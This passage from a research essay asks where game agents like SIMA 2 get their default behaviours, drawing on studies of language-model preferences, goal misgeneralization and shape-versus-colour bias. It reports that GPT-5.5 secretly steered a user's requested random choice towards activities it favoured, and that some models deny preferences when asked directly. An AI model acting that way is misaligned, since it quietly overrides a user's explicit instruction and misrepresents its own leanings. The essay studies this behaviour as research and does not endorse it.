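where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. If the means are 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the means and variances to some of a model's choices and checked how well they predicted the rest. The predictions were more accurate for larger models.

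They also counted cycles, in which a model chooses x over y and y over z, but z over x. If every choice were a coin flip, a quarter of all sets of three options would form a cycle. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%.

These results show that the choices have a consistent order, but a habit can be just as consistent. A model that always chose the option whose first letter came earlier in the alphabet would never produce a cycle. Similarly, a builder cloned from recordings with towers in four corners, at frequencies of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, might choose between free corners in proportion to those frequencies. If only the most and least common corners are free, it picks the most common one 0.4 / 0.5 = 80% of the time. In a slightly different choice model, setting each corner's utility to the logarithm of its frequency reproduces the builder's choice probabilities exactly, even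 though the builder only copies its recordings.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows that when a language model has to answer with a single *token* (a word or part of one), it selects the token in a way that is mathematically identical to a standard economic model of choice, with the network's raw scores as the utilities. The same mathematics would apply to a cloned policy choosing which key to press. A utility function therefore fits choices within one menu of options almost automatically, and a good fit is informative only if the same utilities still fit when the menu or the wording changes.

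Mazeika and colleagues have some evidence that is harder to explain as habit. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results than in smaller models, even when the model had to work out the odds itself. They also asked open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. These questions are the closest their study comes to a vague command, although the model only had to name a painting.

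*Utility Engineering* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the model produced this ranking because it was forced to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries. Its answers favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no middle option, but on a five-point scale with a middle option it answered "No preference" every time.

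Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 survey questions about values and changed only the order of the possible answers, or whether the model had to reply with a number or with text. These changes often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between people in different countries. Asking the models for reasons before they rated job applicants' cover letters also changed some of the ratings considerably. SIMA 2 writes reasoning before it acts, so a leaning measured without reasoning may not be the one that affects its play.

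GPT-4o may have answered "No preference" because the ranking of countries was only ever a way of breaking ties, or because it leans towards some countries but has learned that it should answer neutrally. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny such a preference when asked directly.

For defaults, the forced choice is the more relevant test. A builder that can't speak has no middle option because it has to put the tower somewhere, so even a weak leaning could decide the corner every time, as it does in the formula above when β is tiny. An agent that can ask a clarifying question has something like a middle option. If it always asks when it can, and chooses the near corner only when it can't, the corner is probably a tie-breaker.

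Two papers add to the doubts about a single, stable ranking. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested models on ladders of seven outcomes that differ in amount. When Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, compared the steps of a ladder directly, it agreed with the intended order in 98.2% of cases in one condition. But when models compared each step with a separate statement, their answers often did not follow the same order. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that several hidden rankings account for a model's choices better than one does. If so, a game agent that inherited such rankings might have different defaults depending on which ranking the situation triggered.

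### When the model has to live with its choice

A model can say which outcome is better without having to act on its answer, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, each model chose between two versions of the same job, one with exactly twice as many items as the other. Some jobs were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. When tedious and creative jobs had the same length of output, models usually chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones, and this difference was larger in more capable models.

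Wang and colleagues also gave the models "free time", much like the waiter's day off. Of 400 essays the models wrote on subjects they chose, 84% were contemplative. The researchers then wrote questions to prompt similar essays and offered them alongside real questions from Quora. Nearly every model liked the questions based on its own free writing best.

These choices were more consistent in more capable models, as in *Utility Engineering*. However, in the experiment with questions, six of the 20 models favoured one position on the page so strongly that they would pick it at least 76% of the time between otherwise equal options. Excluding models with a similar bias from an experiment with professional tasks left no clear link between capability and consistency. Likewise, a game agent that always goes left could seem to prefer whatever happens to be there.

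Wang and colleagues argue that many of these leanings are *emergent*, meaning that the goals of training don't easily explain them. An aversion to tedious work is one example, since developers want models to do such work. A model could have picked up the aversion from human writing, where people often complain about tedious work, but Wang and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no access to models from before the later stages of training. Even if the aversion did come from human writing, it might or might not function as a preference now.

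"Pick one of these two jobs" is itself an underspecified command, and the models were free to choose either. The experiment therefore measured defaults, and quite stable ones, but it didn't require the models to sacrifice success at anything they had been told to do. It is also unclear whether a longer answer burdens a model the way an hour of sorting burdens a person. A game agent that inherited the same leaning might respond to "collect wood" by picking up one piece and stopping, but an agent could do that for several other reasons, including a reward that counted the first piece as success.

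Developers have made similar measurements. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic reported the task preferences of Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos in its *system cards*, the documents it publishes about new models. Those tests covered only five qualities of a task, such as how difficult, urgent or harmful it was. The forum post *Do LLMs have stable preferences* applied the Claude 4 method to several models and ways of answering. It kept Anthropic's option of declining the task and gave that option a score of zero, so a negative score marks a task the model would tend to decline, which a plain ranking doesn't show.

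In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing whether a preference can override an instruction. They asked models to score 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, a user described a group of friends who couldn't agree on their weekend plans and asked the model to pick one of two activities completely at random, ignoring any preferences. A model that followed the instruction would choose each activity about half the time, whatever scores it had given them.

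For GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's score and how often the model picked it was 0.82. The correlation was still 0.53 when the model could look up the current time to the microsecond and use the digits to choose at random. The model always looked up the time, but it often decided what the digits meant only after seeing them. With a tool that flipped a coin, the correlation fell to 0.14.

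This result fits the working definition better than the others do. The leaning appeared across many activities and several wordings. The model found a new way to act on it when its tools changed, and gave up some of the randomness the user had asked for. However, GPT-5.5 mostly did as the user asked when given a coin, and Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting.

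A defender of the speaker view could reply that the models may have been steering the friends towards activities they judged good for the friends, and away from expensive or risky plans. Betley and colleagues tested this by asking the models to score how good each activity would be for the user. The models' own preferences usually predicted their picks better, but the preference scores and the benefit scores were so similar that the researchers couldn't rule out the reply. The researchers also suggest that the bias may come from training models to put safety ahead of instructions in some situations, with this priority carrying over to situations where it shouldn't apply. Even if the bias did come from training, the models would still be acting on it.

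### From a chat model's answers to a game agent's conduct

None of these studies measured the defaults of an agent that plays from screen images. To apply their findings to SIMA 2, we have to assume that a leaning in a language model's answers also affects how it carries out tasks, that the leaning survives training on a game, and that it is relevant to the choices the game's commands leave open.

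Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested the first assumption using only text tasks. They asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries, and fitted utilities that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. Zhou and Ackerman used other language models as judges to compare work done for an outcome the model had ranked high with work done for one it had ranked low. They also changed the prompt in other ways to check that the models could do better or worse at all.

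| Version of the prompt | Compared with | How often its result won |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor funds an outcome the model ranks high | An outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Stresses the importance of doing well | No such appeal | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Sponsor funds something harmful | No sponsor | 40.5% |

A plain request for effort improved the work, and a harmful cause made it worse, but the models' own rankings made no detectable difference. A strong and consistent preference between two options may therefore have no influence on how well a model does something else. However, Zhou and Ackerman report that *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that preferences affected models' advice about donations and what they refused to do, with mixed or no effects on how well they performed. In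 an exploratory test, Betley and colleagues also found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

Defaults may be more like the donation advice than the essays. An agent given an open command has to select something, and a preference can affect what it selects without making it work any harder. So the null result for essays is stronger evidence that preferences don't affect effort than that they don't affect defaults.

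*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) compared what models said they liked with what they did while navigating a virtual environment, and found reliable correlations between the two. This is the closest available evidence, but the study tested chat models rather than agents trained to play games.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) reports a less favourable result from three text games in which players' interests conflict. Preferences measured with standard economic questionnaires didn't consistently predict how the models played. A description fitted to a model's play in one game did help predict its play in the others, so play in the games seems to reflect something the questionnaires don't measure.

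Besides a player's preferences, Abels and colleagues estimate how far ahead it plans, how much it discounts the future, how often it repeats its last action and how often it makes mistakes. In the tower example, a builder that looks only a few steps ahead may go to the nearest corner because the others are too far away for it to plan for, and one that tends to repeat itself may build where it built last time. An experimenter who assumed that the builder plans perfectly could mistake either behaviour for a preference for that corner.

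Training on a game may also change the leanings the language model started with. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced the model's political bias even in new scenarios. Nebula largely lost its habit of placing blocks against a structure after some extra training with examples. However, SIMA 2's game training included ordinary Gemini data, so some of Gemini's leanings may have survived. Nobody appears to have measured the same leaning before and after such training. The choice of model also matters. Wang and colleagues tested three Gemini models, but not Flash-Lite, on which SIMA 2 is based.

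The studies' subject matter is also a problem, because a ranking of countries or weekend activities doesn't imply anything about corners, mugs or how much wood to collect. If a leaning does have an obvious counterpart in a game, it would probably affect play through the agent's written reasoning, for example when SIMA 2 decides how to handle a loosely worded request. It is harder to see how a taste for contemplative essays would affect which way the agent turns at a fork. The Gemini 4 Argon agents that beat Minecraft are a better place to look for inherited leanings, because they play entirely by reading and writing text, as the chat models in these studies do.

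Asking SIMA 2 what it prefers would be a poor way to find out. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' descriptions of their own behaviour predicted that behaviour less well than other models' descriptions of themselves did (0.24 against 0.35 on the paper's measure). The models seemed to know how AI systems generally behave but little about themselves in particular. The version of SIMA 2 with Gemini Pro did say that it had not enjoyed playing, but this is even weaker evidence because the agent had been told to do the opposite of what its user said.

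## Does the default follow the training data? Experiments that retrain the agent

Retraining an agent is a better test than asking it what it prefers, because an experimenter can change the training data and keep everything else the same. Suppose one builder learns from players who usually used the nearest corner, and another from players who usually used the farthest. If each builder does what its own players did, the default comes from the data. If both go to the nearest corner anyway, the network's design or its way of learning better explains the default. If two builders trained on the same data with different random seeds choose different corners, the choice is due to chance.

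Nobody appears to have retrained an agent like SIMA to test this. The available experiments used much smaller networks, mostly trained by reinforcement learning in simple rooms and mazes, and only one gave its agent commands.

### Does a new word mean the shape or the colour?

When young children hear a new word for an unfamiliar object, they tend to assume it refers to the object's shape and not to its colour or size. Psychologists call this the *shape bias*. *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (Hill, Clark and colleagues, 2017) tested whether an agent would develop the same bias.

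Their agent started with random weights. In each episode it stood in a small 3D room with two objects and received a one-word command, such as "pencil" or "blue". It earned a reward for bumping into the right object and a penalty for bumping into the wrong one. "Pencil" could mean a pencil of any colour, and "blue" could mean any blue object.

The agent also learned nonsense words, such as "dax". In training, "dax" always referred to a black pencil, and the agent never saw black objects or pencils in any other context. Looking for something black and looking for a pencil therefore earned the same reward. In the test, the agent received the word "dax" in a room with, for example, a blue pencil and a black fork, so it had to choose between the shape and the colour.

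Hill and colleagues scored each choice of the matching shape as +10 and each choice of the matching colour as −10, then averaged the scores over 1,000 test episodes. An agent that chose the shape with probability q would average 20q − 10, so an average of zero means no bias. They compared three training regimes.

| Shape words taught | Colour words taught | Bias on a new word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | Strongly towards colour |
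| 8 | 8 | Towards colour |
| 20 | 0 | Towards shape |

The data clearly matter, since the same kind of agent leaned towards colour or shape depending on its vocabulary. But the result in the balanced regime is hard to explain by the training prior alone. Half of the agent's ordinary words referred to shapes and half to colours, and "dax" always fitted both readings. A policy that only reproduced these frequencies would choose the pencil half the time and score zero. Hill and colleagues' agent learned from reward rather than recordings, but the prediction is the same because the reward didn't favour either reading.

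The extra lean towards colour is an *inductive bias*, which comes from the network's design or learning procedure and not from the frequencies in its data. A simple formula separates the two influences:

log [P(colour) / P(shape)] = log (f_colour / f_shape) + b

Here f_colour and f_shape are how often the training words refer to colours and shapes, and b is the inductive bias. With eight words of each kind, the first term is zero, so b alone determines the agent's preference. If b were 0.85, for example, the agent would choose the colour 70% of the time, and shape words would have to be 2.3 times as common as colour words to cancel the bias.

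The formula is only a rough guide. It implies that an agent taught no colour words would always choose the shape, however few shape words it knew. But Hill and colleagues report that the agent showed a notable shape bias only after they taught it a larger set of 20 shape words, so the number of examples matters as well as the proportion.

They also trained 16 copies of each agent with different settings and reported only the five that performed best. This selection is reasonable for studying how agents learn words, but it hides how much the bias varied between copies.

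### Why colour is easier

Hill and colleagues suggest that their agent favoured colour because colour is directly available in the image. Each pixel is three numbers, for red, green and blue, while a shape is a pattern across many pixels. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) similarly explains that a network can recognise a colour from a single pixel.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured this ease before training. They made images of objects that varied in shape, texture and colour, and ran them through two standard image networks with random weights. Linear probes decoded colour best, then shape, then texture.

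The networks then trained on images in which two features always went together. For instance, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange, so a network could learn the labels from either shape or color. After training, the networks mainly represented whichever feature had been easier to read before training. The other feature sometimes became harder to read than it had been, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

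This is good evidence for inductive bias, because the order of colour, shape and texture existed before the networks saw any labels. Hermann and Lampinen also found that networks sometimes relied on an easy feature that predicted the label less reliably than a harder one. A default can therefore go against the frequencies in the data as well as break ties between them.

Training can still overcome the bias. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) trained agents to find the odd one out among four objects. During training, the target differed from the others in colour, shape and texture at once. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents trained with reward alone usually chose the object with the unique colour.

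Other agents also had to predict short written explanations as they played, and these always mentioned the same feature, such as shape. These agents chose the object that was unique in that feature more than 85% of the time. The explanations therefore changed the default without changing which choices earned reward or how often. The agents learned to produce language but never received a command, and Lampinen and colleagues trained only three agents per condition.

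Something similar could happen in SIMA 2, which learned to write the reasons that Gemini Pro had supplied for recorded actions. If those reasons often mentioned distance, learning to write them might strengthen a default to the nearest object, even if the players' choices stayed the same. An experimenter could test this by rewriting the reasons without changing the recordings.

### The yellow line and the moved coin

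In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave agents a similar choice without verbal instructions. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line at a random place in a maze, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line instead. Training had not established whether the colour or the shape mattered.

The agent went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 test runs, excluding runs where the red line blocked its way. Langosco and colleagues got consistent results across several seeds. On its own, this looks like the colour bias that Hill and colleagues found.

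Langosco and colleagues' experiment with CoinRun, a simple platform game, is more informative about the effect of the training data. The agent starts on the left and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the right-hand end.

They then retrained agents with the coin placed randomly in some training levels. Moving it in just 2% of levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin. The overall frequencies had barely changed, since an agent that always ran to the end would still have earned the reward in at least 98% of training levels. But in a few levels, the coin and the end of the level were now in different places.

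The same should apply to a builder trained on recordings where the chosen corner is always both the nearest and the left one. Thousands more like these wouldn't teach it whether to choose the nearest corner or the left one, but a few where the nearest corner is on the right might. Nebula learned to stop placing blocks against a structure in much the same way, from a small set of extra examples.

The training method can also determine how much those few cases count. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises average reward, and an agent that ran to the end in every level would lose at most 2% of it. Training could easily stop before correcting such a small loss. Another method minimises the largest *regret*, which is the gap between the most the agent could have earned in a level and what it did earn. If the agent runs to the end in a level where the coin has been moved, its regret is the whole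 reward, however rare such levels are.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent can learn the wrong goal when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the largest regret. In grid-world experiments, current regret-based methods were more robust than varying the levels at random, though they didn't always find the ideal policy. An agent's default in the same game can therefore depend on how the training levels are chosen and what the training method optimises.

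### A thousand agents and three colour channels

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) repeated the yellow gem experiment and found a problem with the images. The software shrank each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before passing it to the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line invisible in about half and the gem invisible in about a fifth. In some of the original tests, the agent may therefore have gone to an object because it was the only one it could see, rather than because of its colour.

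Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version in which both objects were always visible and had pure colours. The mazes were 5 by 5 squares and had no dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. A training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they were able to train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes.

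Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured each agent's preference by how often it reached one object before the other, and its skill by how many steps it took. A trained agent needed about 4 steps on average, compared with 96 for one that moved at random. Agents sometimes stepped on one object on the way to the other. This happened about 20% of the time when one object was invisible, so the researchers treated a choice rate of 80% as a full preference.

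The researchers first trained 100 agents to find a yellow line, changing only the seed. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, but several equally skilled agents had no preference. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. Changing the line's colour apparently turned a preference for colour into a preference for shape.

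The explanation lies in how screens encode colour. An agent receives each image as three separate grids of numbers, or *channels*, for red, green and blue. Yellow has high values in the red and green channels and none in blue. On a black background, the objects appear as follows:

| Object | In the red channel | In the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | Line | Line |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem |
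| Red line | Line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line |

An agent may learn to find the yellow line through the green channel. When it then has to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, only the gem shows up in that channel, so the agent goes to the gem and seems to care about colour. When it has to choose between a green line and a yellow gem, both show up, and the line looks exactly like the one from training, so the agent goes to the line and seems to care about shape. An agent that relies on the red channel makes the opposite choice in each case.

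Either channel would have worked in training, so which one an agent relied on was arbitrary. To test this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and let them choose between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference and had presumably learned to use both channels. An agent's preference for the green line over the red one explained 56% of the variation in its preference for the yellow gem over the red line.

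That is strong support, but weaker than Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem, so it seems to have learned something about shape as well. They also trained agents to find a red line on a black background, where only the red channel contains useful information. The account suggests these agents should prefer a yellow line to a red gem, because the yellow line looks the same as the original in the red channel. About half pursued the gem, and the researchers say they can't explain why.

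The result is also a reason to be careful when naming defaults. "Prefers yellow" described most of the original agents' choices well but gave the wrong prediction once the line turned green. Similarly, a builder that seems to prefer the nearest corner may be heading for whichever corner takes up most of the screen. The two descriptions would predict different choices if the experimenter changed the camera's angle.

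### How much can the seed change?

In the maze, the random seed could reverse an agent's preference without affecting its skill. To look for rarer effects, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line, which appears in all three color channels, and gave them 11 pairs of objects to choose between. Only one of the 512, a skilled agent, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

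The seed set both the network's starting weights and the mazes the agent trained on, so the agents saw different mazes from the same generator. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the variation came from the starting weights and how much from small differences in experience. A further test could fix the mazes and change only the starting weights.

Image networks also vary with the seed, though less. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) trained 15 copies of a network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random starting weights. They then showed each network an object and two others, one with the same shape and one with the same colour, and recorded which of the two it treated as more similar to the first.

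The networks matched photographs from psychology experiments by shape 63% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. They classified ImageNet photographs with nearly identical accuracy, and the small differences in accuracy didn't explain the differences in shape bias. The bias also rose and fell considerably during training, so stopping at another point could have produced a different result from the same seed.

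All 15 networks ended up favouring shape, which seems to contradict Hill and colleagues, whose agent processed images with a similar type of network but leaned towards colour when its shape and colour words were balanced. Hill and colleagues note that ImageNet has many more categories based on shape than on colour, and they think this matters more than the design of the network. Ritter and colleagues attribute the shape bias to the data and the architecture together.

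The two seed experiments are consistent if chance matters most where the training data give the least guidance. ImageNet's labels pushed every network towards shape, so the seed changed only the strength of the bias. The yellow line gave agents no reason to favour the red channel or the green one, so the choice could depend on the seed. A command that four corners satisfy equally well is more like the second case, provided that the recordings don't favour one corner either.

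### Goals from earlier training

SIMA 2 went through several stages of training, and its defaults could come from any of them. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how stages combine. They trained agents to pursue one object and then, in many cases, another.

The objects came in three colours (red, blue and black) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Brown and Young first trained a separate agent on each of the 12 combinations. They then made eight copies of every agent and trained each copy on a different red or black object, which gave 108 agents in all. Each stage lasted 3 million steps in randomly generated mazes. The agents received only images, with no language.

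For the test, the researchers added a new colour and two new shapes, giving 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair. An agent that had learned only to reach one particular object might have chosen erratically between two unfamiliar ones.

The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to fit a score for each object, separately for each agent, much as chess ratings summarise the results of games. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This consistency shows that a default can extend well beyond the situations an agent has trained on, though it doesn't establish a preference, just as it doesn't for the language models in *Utility Engineering*.

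On average, shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour, the opposite of what happened with Hill and colleagues' agent. Crosses had the most influence, and black had the least, probably because the maze walls were also black. The objects were fairly large (16 by 16 pixels), whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent often saw only a few coloured pixels. That may have made shape easier to learn, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Hermann and Lampinen's objects were even larger and colour still took precedence. Convolutional networks, the usual type for images, evidently have no fixed bias towards colour or shape.

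Preferences from earlier training also persisted. An agent trained with a blue diamond as its goal, and then with a red cross, still favoured blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature brought any reward in the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for it, and the agent learned less about the new feature.

Brown and Young explain these effects with a model that they call *latent policy gradients*. It treats an object's value as the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. Training on a goal raises these values until the goal is worth a fixed amount, which we can set to 1. In a simplified form, the new value of a feature x after training on goal g is

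v_new(x) = v_old(x) + [1 − v_old(g)] × K(x, g) / K(g, g)

K measures how strongly training on one thing affects the value of another. Brown and Young estimated it from the agents' choices. The term in square brackets is how far the goal still falls short of full value, so an agent that already values the goal highly has little left to learn.

For a red cross, the estimated K is 4.10 for red and 8.47 for cross, which add up to 12.57 for the whole object. An agent that starts with every value at zero therefore ends up with values of 4.10 / 12.57 = 0.33 for red and 0.67 for cross. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

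| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.33 | −0.04 | 0.67 |
| Red diamond | 0.56 | 0.44 | −0.14 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.58 |

After training on a red diamond, the agent already values red, so a red cross starts at 0.56 − 0.14 = 0.42. That leaves 0.58 to divide between red and cross. The cross ends up at 0.25, much less than the 0.67 it would have had without the earlier training. If the agent trains on the red cross first, the cross ends up at 0.58. Two agents can therefore train on the same two objects for the same length of time and still have different defaults. If both had to choose between a blue cross and a red ring, the cross would attract the agent that learned about crosses first more strongly than it would attract the other agent.

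In a larger set of 298 agents, Brown and Young's full model correctly predicted the agents' preferred objects in 87.7% of clear cases. A version that used only the last stage of training was right in 77.3%, so earlier stages matter a good deal. A version that used both stages but ignored their order was right in 87.1%, almost as often as the full model. Order can make a large difference for a particular pair of goals, even though it doesn't explain much of the overall variation.

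Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, which is the main weakness of their work. They argue that the many similar combinations of goals serve much the same purpose as extra seeds, which is reasonable for averages. But given Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results, explaining any single agent's default by its training history would be risky without repeating the run. All the agents also used the same architecture and learning algorithm.

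### The case for architecture and chance

Together, these experiments are good evidence that some defaults don't come from the recordings, the speaker or anything the agent is trying to achieve. Hill and colleagues' agent favoured colour when the words it was taught were balanced. Hermann and Lampinen found the same ordering of features in untrained networks. Ramanauskas and Şimşek produced opposite preferences from the same training procedure, with no loss of skill.

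This matters for large agents because developers rarely train them many times. If one run in ten produced an unusual default, there would be a 73% chance (0.9³) that none of SIMA 1's three training runs showed it. If one run in 500 did, the chance would be 99.4%. Someone who studied only a released agent with such a default could spend a long time searching the recordings for the habit behind it, even though no player had that habit.

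However, SIMA's defaults may depend less on chance than the maze agents' did. The maze agents started from random weights and learned a single task, so nothing in their training favoured a particular colour channel. SIMA 1 started partly from pretrained networks and learned from recordings of people, which are full of small regularities. If players went to the nearest corner even slightly more often, the data would push every run in the same direction. CoinRun shows that a little evidence can be enough to do this, at least when it clearly separates two goals.

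Commands might also reduce the role of chance. Only Hill and colleagues' agent followed commands, and each was a single word. The maze and CoinRun agents had no language, and the image networks only compared or classified pictures. Training left open which feature mattered for these systems. A vague command also leaves something open, but it rules out many alternatives. An agent told to "build a tower in a corner" has at least learned what people usually do after hearing those words.

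### An accident can still become a goal

A builder that favours a corner only because of its seed may still pursue that corner persistently. In the maze experiments, for example, an agent that happened to learn the green channel finds its way through mazes it has never seen to whatever object shows up in that channel, usually in about four steps, rather than repeating a fixed series of moves. So an agent can pursue an outcome by varied means, which is one part of the working definition of a preference, even if it came to favour that outcome arbitrarily.

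Langosco and colleagues propose a way to measure this kind of pursuit. They calculate how likely an agent's path would be if it were heading for some goal, averaged over many possible goals, and how likely the same path would be if the agent were a "device", which follows a fixed policy without aiming at anything. The explanation that makes the path more likely is the better one.

Langosco and colleagues tried this in a small grid world, on a path that led to where the goal had been during training rather than to its new position. The goal-seeking explanation was millions of times more likely than the device explanation. The device explanation was better for an agent that had memorised its moves and got stuck when it started somewhere else. The test doesn't depend on why the agent has its goal, so it treats a goal that came from the seed like any other. They warn that the calculation quickly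 becomes impractical in larger worlds.

It is harder to show that such an agent would give up success for its goal. The CoinRun agent lost its reward by running past the coin, but that may not have been a sacrifice. The part of its network that estimated future reward gave about the same estimate whether or not a coin was visible. Like FILM with the word "red", the agent may never have used the information it needed to succeed.

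Another of Langosco and colleagues' games comes closer. The agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, which are the only source of reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory at the top of the screen and left the remaining chests unopened.

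This agent knew how to open chests, so when it chased useless keys, it missed out on reward it could have earned. It clearly learned to pursue keys in training, where they were scarce and useful, but it kept pursuing them when they no longer helped. However, the agent couldn't receive commands, so the experiment can't show whether it would have left the keys alone if told to open a chest.

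## Does the agent hold to its default? Tests on a finished agent

Unlike the key collector, an agent that takes commands can be asked for something that conflicts with its default, to see whether it complies. An experimenter can also add a drawback to the default, or look inside the network while the agent chooses. None of these tests requires retraining the agent, so they are practical for large systems like SIMA.

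### Changing the command

Suppose a builder puts its tower in the near corner whenever the command leaves the corner open. An experimenter could leave the command blank, reword it, ask for the far corner, or interrupt with a new task. The four explanations predict the following:

| Change | Habit | Speaker inference | Own preference | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank command | Whatever players usually did in that scene | A pause, a question, or a guess at what most people would want | The near corner | Whatever the network responds to most strongly |
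| Same request in new words | A change, if those words went with other behaviour in the recordings | No change | No change | Possibly a change, for no obvious reason |
| Request for the far corner | The far corner | The far corner | Sometimes the near corner | The far corner |
| New task halfway through | Often carrying on, if players rarely switched | Switching, unless the speaker probably wants the tower finished | Switching, but perhaps returning to the corner later | No clear prediction |

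Only the preference explanation clearly predicts that the builder will sometimes disobey a clear request. But cloned agents also sometimes disobey, as STEVE-1 did when it fell back on its prior behaviour.

SIMA 1's research environments include two tests of this kind. One checks that the agent leaves the distractor objects alone, and the other changes the goal partway through to check that the agent switches. Abi Raad and colleagues report success rates by environment and by skill, which average these tests with many others, so readers can't tell from these rates how often SIMA 1 touched a distractor or failed to switch.

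Knowing which distractors the agent touched would be useful. An agent that copies players should tend to touch objects that players often handled, whereas one with a colour bias might touch anything red. An agent with a preference should choose the same object across many tasks, even when that object is hard to reach.

The interruption test is harder to interpret because the new command is usually underspecified. "Go to the campfire" doesn't say whether to abandon the current task or finish it first. If a tower needs only one more block, many people would expect the builder to place it before leaving. SIMA 1 might also carry on because it remembers earlier moments, so for a while its input still resembles that of a player heading for the old goal. Interrupting at different points would help separate these explanations. A considerate builder should carry on only when it has nearly finished,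 while one with a habit of carrying on should also do so in the middle of a task.

*SIMA 2* adds checks on what the agent does after finishing a task. Besides the limit on further actions, some tasks require the text that signals success to stay on the screen for several seconds. The paper also includes many more tests that give the agent a new instruction each time it completes one. The SIMA Team regards staying still as a sign that the agent recognises when a task is complete.

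Stillness could also be a trained habit, because the training data included inactivity after completed tasks. The agent may have learned to stop when a success message appears. An experimenter could hide the message, or show it too early, and see when the agent stops.

This training also removes a chance to look for preferences. The time after a task is the closest a game agent comes to free time, when it could pursue a preference of its own. SIMA 2 learned to do nothing then, so its stillness isn't good evidence that it has no preferences.

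### Robot arms that ignore their instructions

Most data on altered commands come from robotics. A *vision-language-action model* is a network that maps images and text to robot actions. The SIMA Team describes SIMA 2 as one, although it controls a game character and the models below control robot arms. Researchers often test the robot models on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks such as "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket."

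Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from tiny shifts in where the objects start, so a model can succeed by recognising the scene. When they replaced the command about the salad dressing with "xxx", the arm still reached for the dressing and tried to put it in the basket, moving almost as it had before. This is an illustrative case, and they give no count of how often it happened.

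In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) reworded the commands given to ten models. Success rates fell by an average of 25.3 percentage points, much less than when they moved the camera or changed the arm's starting position. For one model, OpenVLA-OFT, the rate fell only from 97.1% to 81.5%. A model with such a small drop might understand the new wording, pick out a few keywords, or hardly use the command at all. Fei and colleagues doubted the keyword explanation because some of their rewordings replaced the keywords.

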